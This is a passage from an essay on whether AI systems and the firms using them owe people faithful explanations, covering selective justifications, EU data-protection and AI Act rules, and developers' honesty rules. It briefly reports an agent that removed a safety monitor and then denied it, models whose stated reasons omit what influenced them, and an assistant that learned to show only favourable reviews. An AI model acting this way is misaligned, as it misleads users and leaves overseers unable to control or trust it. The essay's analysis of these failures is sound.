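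A bank can shorten an explanation without doing this. Vredenburgh mentions that American credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing someone. The lender is still selecting reasons, but has to select them by importance. Here the postcode lowered the applicant's score by twice as many points as her income did, so the bank would have to include it.

Critics doubt that a general right to explanation is the best way to protect people. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. In a paper that the research group MINT summarises in *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

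Outcomes can reveal things that explanations hide. As Vredenburgh notes, American regulators look for discrimination by comparing the rates at which an employer hires people from different groups. If one group's rate is 80 percent or less of the highest group's, that is a warning sign. However respectable its reasons sounded, an employer that hired 30 percent of applicants from one group and 21 percent from another would fail this test, since 21 is 70 percent of 30. But a fair overall pattern doesn't help someone whose file contains a mistake. She needs to know what information about her the system used, so explanations and outcome checks seem to serve different purposes.

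Vredenburgh also worries that a simplified account of a complex system could be a "misleading pseudo-explanation" that gives people an illusion of understanding. One answer is to provide experts free of charge, who can compare many cases and notice patterns that no applicant could see. Where a system imposes serious harms or decides who gets what they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out methods that leave people unable to understand how to comply with the rules.

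### Is a selected reason manipulative?

Even if a company owes its users no explanation, it shouldn't manipulate them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. On one view, it bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising is supposed to do. On another, it exploits weaknesses in that reasoning. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator accepts.

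The traveller reasons quite well from the assumption that the three hotel reviews are a fair sample, so the reviews don't bypass her reasoning. But they exploit a weakness, since people often fail to allow for selection even when they know about it. The receivers in the urn experiment made this mistake.

On Noggle's account, whether the selection of reviews is manipulative depends on who chose them and why. A company manipulates readers if it designs its assistant to show only favourable reviews, knowing that this will make them overconfident. If the assistant merely learned to do this in training, perhaps nobody was trying to mislead the traveller. But a company can't use that excuse if it discovers the behaviour and keeps it because it increases bookings.

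This is a reason not to rest the case against selected justifications on manipulation alone. It is often hard to show what a model was trying to do, but much easier to show that its readers are overconfident and that the company could correct them.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold reasons?

Some people might object that hiding justifications to prevent overreliance treats adults as if they can't be trusted with an argument. This objection would be strong if a company refused to give reasons to a user who asked for them. She may know something that makes the reasons useful, but the company would have decided for her that they would do more harm than good.

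The objection is weaker when the company leaves out a justification by default but provides it on request. The user loses little by not seeing a paragraph that would have been just as convincing for a wrong answer. The paragraph also may not give the model's real reason, which she might have a stronger claim to know.

Selecting reasons for someone's own good can be more paternalistic than giving none. An assistant that tells a patient about the risk of a stroke, but leaves out a harmless side effect of her tablets, has decided which choice she should make and selected its reasons to support it. If it had given no reasons, she would at least have known to ask. It could respect her choice and still be brief by saying that it has left out minor side effects and offering to list them.

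None of this justifies keeping reasons from the loan applicant, who isn't deciding whether to follow the AI's advice.

### What EU law requires

European law gives people in the applicant's position the clearest protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the applicant's consent, she can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

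The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, the firm sent her a score and said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the firm's account was false.

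The EU court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It also had to show her which of her personal data the system had used, and the system's complexity did not excuse the firm from explaining it. If the firm's account didn't match the profiling behind the refusal, the firm had to explain how it had obtained the real result.

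So the GDPR requires an explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible. The judgment suggests that a court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The bank in the earlier example could try to give one by telling the applicant only how a different income would have changed her result. That explanation should fail, because she still wouldn't know that the system had used her postcode.

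It is less certain that CK could check an explanation herself. An expert in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula, the values it assigned her, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify the firm's account. The EU court didn't go that far. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, because someone can check the explanation even when its reader can't. But it can be slow. More than five years after an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, she was still trying to enforce the decision.

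A bank that used a language model to make such decisions couldn't safely meet this duty by passing on the model's explanation, because in Young's tests such explanations often left out what had actually influenced the model. The bank would do better to rerun the model with the applicant's income and postcode changed one at a time, and report which changes altered the result.

The GDPR's protection also has a gap, because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The same court narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score can count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the decision may still fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer really considers each case. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw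 Goddard (2026).

The EU's AI Act adds rules for users and for people affected by decisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for credit assessment and employment.

| Article of the AI Act | Whom it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
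|---|---|---|
| 5: ban on harmful manipulation | Anyone a system influences | Has applied since February 2025 |
| 14: human oversight | People who supervise high-risk systems | Applies to credit and employment systems from 2 December 2027 |
| 86: explanation of individual decisions | People affected by decisions | Unclear |

Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where these materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Three flattering hotel reviews would almost never meet that test, but a selected justification that led a patient to refuse treatment might. It is hard to say whether a habit learned in training counts as "purposefully" manipulative, although the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well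 as those that aim to. The 2026 amendment added two bans to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December. They don't affect justifications, because they concern intimate images made without consent and material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The article doesn't require a written justification. If a justification made supervisors agree with the system more often without helping them notice errors, leaving it out would probably serve the article's purpose better.

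Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a human made the final decision, so it would help the applicant whose loan officer took the AI's advice. It doesn't expressly require accuracy, but a false account could hardly describe the main elements of a decision, and the EU court has already interpreted the similar phrase in the GDPR as requiring accuracy.

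It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. However, it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

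### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own rules on honesty, which are in some ways stricter than the law. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, honesty and transparency, now means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

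*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model should approach questions objectively but can take a side when asked. This exception is reasonable because someone who asks for the best case for a hotel knows that she is getting one side.

Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

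Mowshowitz also quotes a passage on paternalism from the new version, according to which a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines her agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually think as a decision she has already made. By the same reasoning, an assistant could tell the patient why it thinks she should take the tablets, but it shouldn't hide the side effect to make sure she takes them.

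Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, takes a similarly broad view of honesty. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, it should treat that as a warning sign. Its visible reasoning should also reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour.

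Models don't always follow these rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin also reports that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A model will also find it hard to follow a rule against creating false impressions if it doesn't recognise when it has made something up, as the prosecutor models trained by Wei and colleagues sometimes didn't.

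### When decision-makers would rather not know

Two experiments cast doubt on a common assumption behind the case for disclosure, that people will use explanations to correct unfair decisions.

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations.

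Chan interprets this to mean that participants preferred not to know about discrimination that was making them money. They might instead have thought that the explanations wouldn't help them predict repayment. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. But doubts about usefulness can't easily account for why the avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

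Showing justifications only on request makes sense for a user who wants the right answer, but a loan officer whose pay depends on repayment has a reason not to ask. A bank could get more of its officers to read explanations by removing any mention of race and gender, but that would also remove the information that might have led them to treat borrowers more fairly. Applicants and regulators don't share the officers' incentive, so the bank should send explanations to them whether or not its officers want to read them.

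Even people who read explanations may not make fairer decisions. Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl had an AI predict from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants saw its recommendations with certain words highlighted as its reasons, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words such as "he" or "she".

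Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the explanations didn't make decisions better or fairer overall. Participants seem to have treated a mention of gender as a sign that the recommendation was wrong, and its absence as some reassurance. Neither inference is reliable, because an AI can mention gender and still be right about a particular person, and it can discriminate through other words that are more common in men's biographies.

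A company could therefore reduce overrides by leaving gender out of its explanations without making its system fairer. An applicant who received such an explanation would be no more able to notice the omission than the law students who judged the biased bail classifier. Her right to a faithful explanation thus depends on a regulator or court that can compare the explanation with the system.
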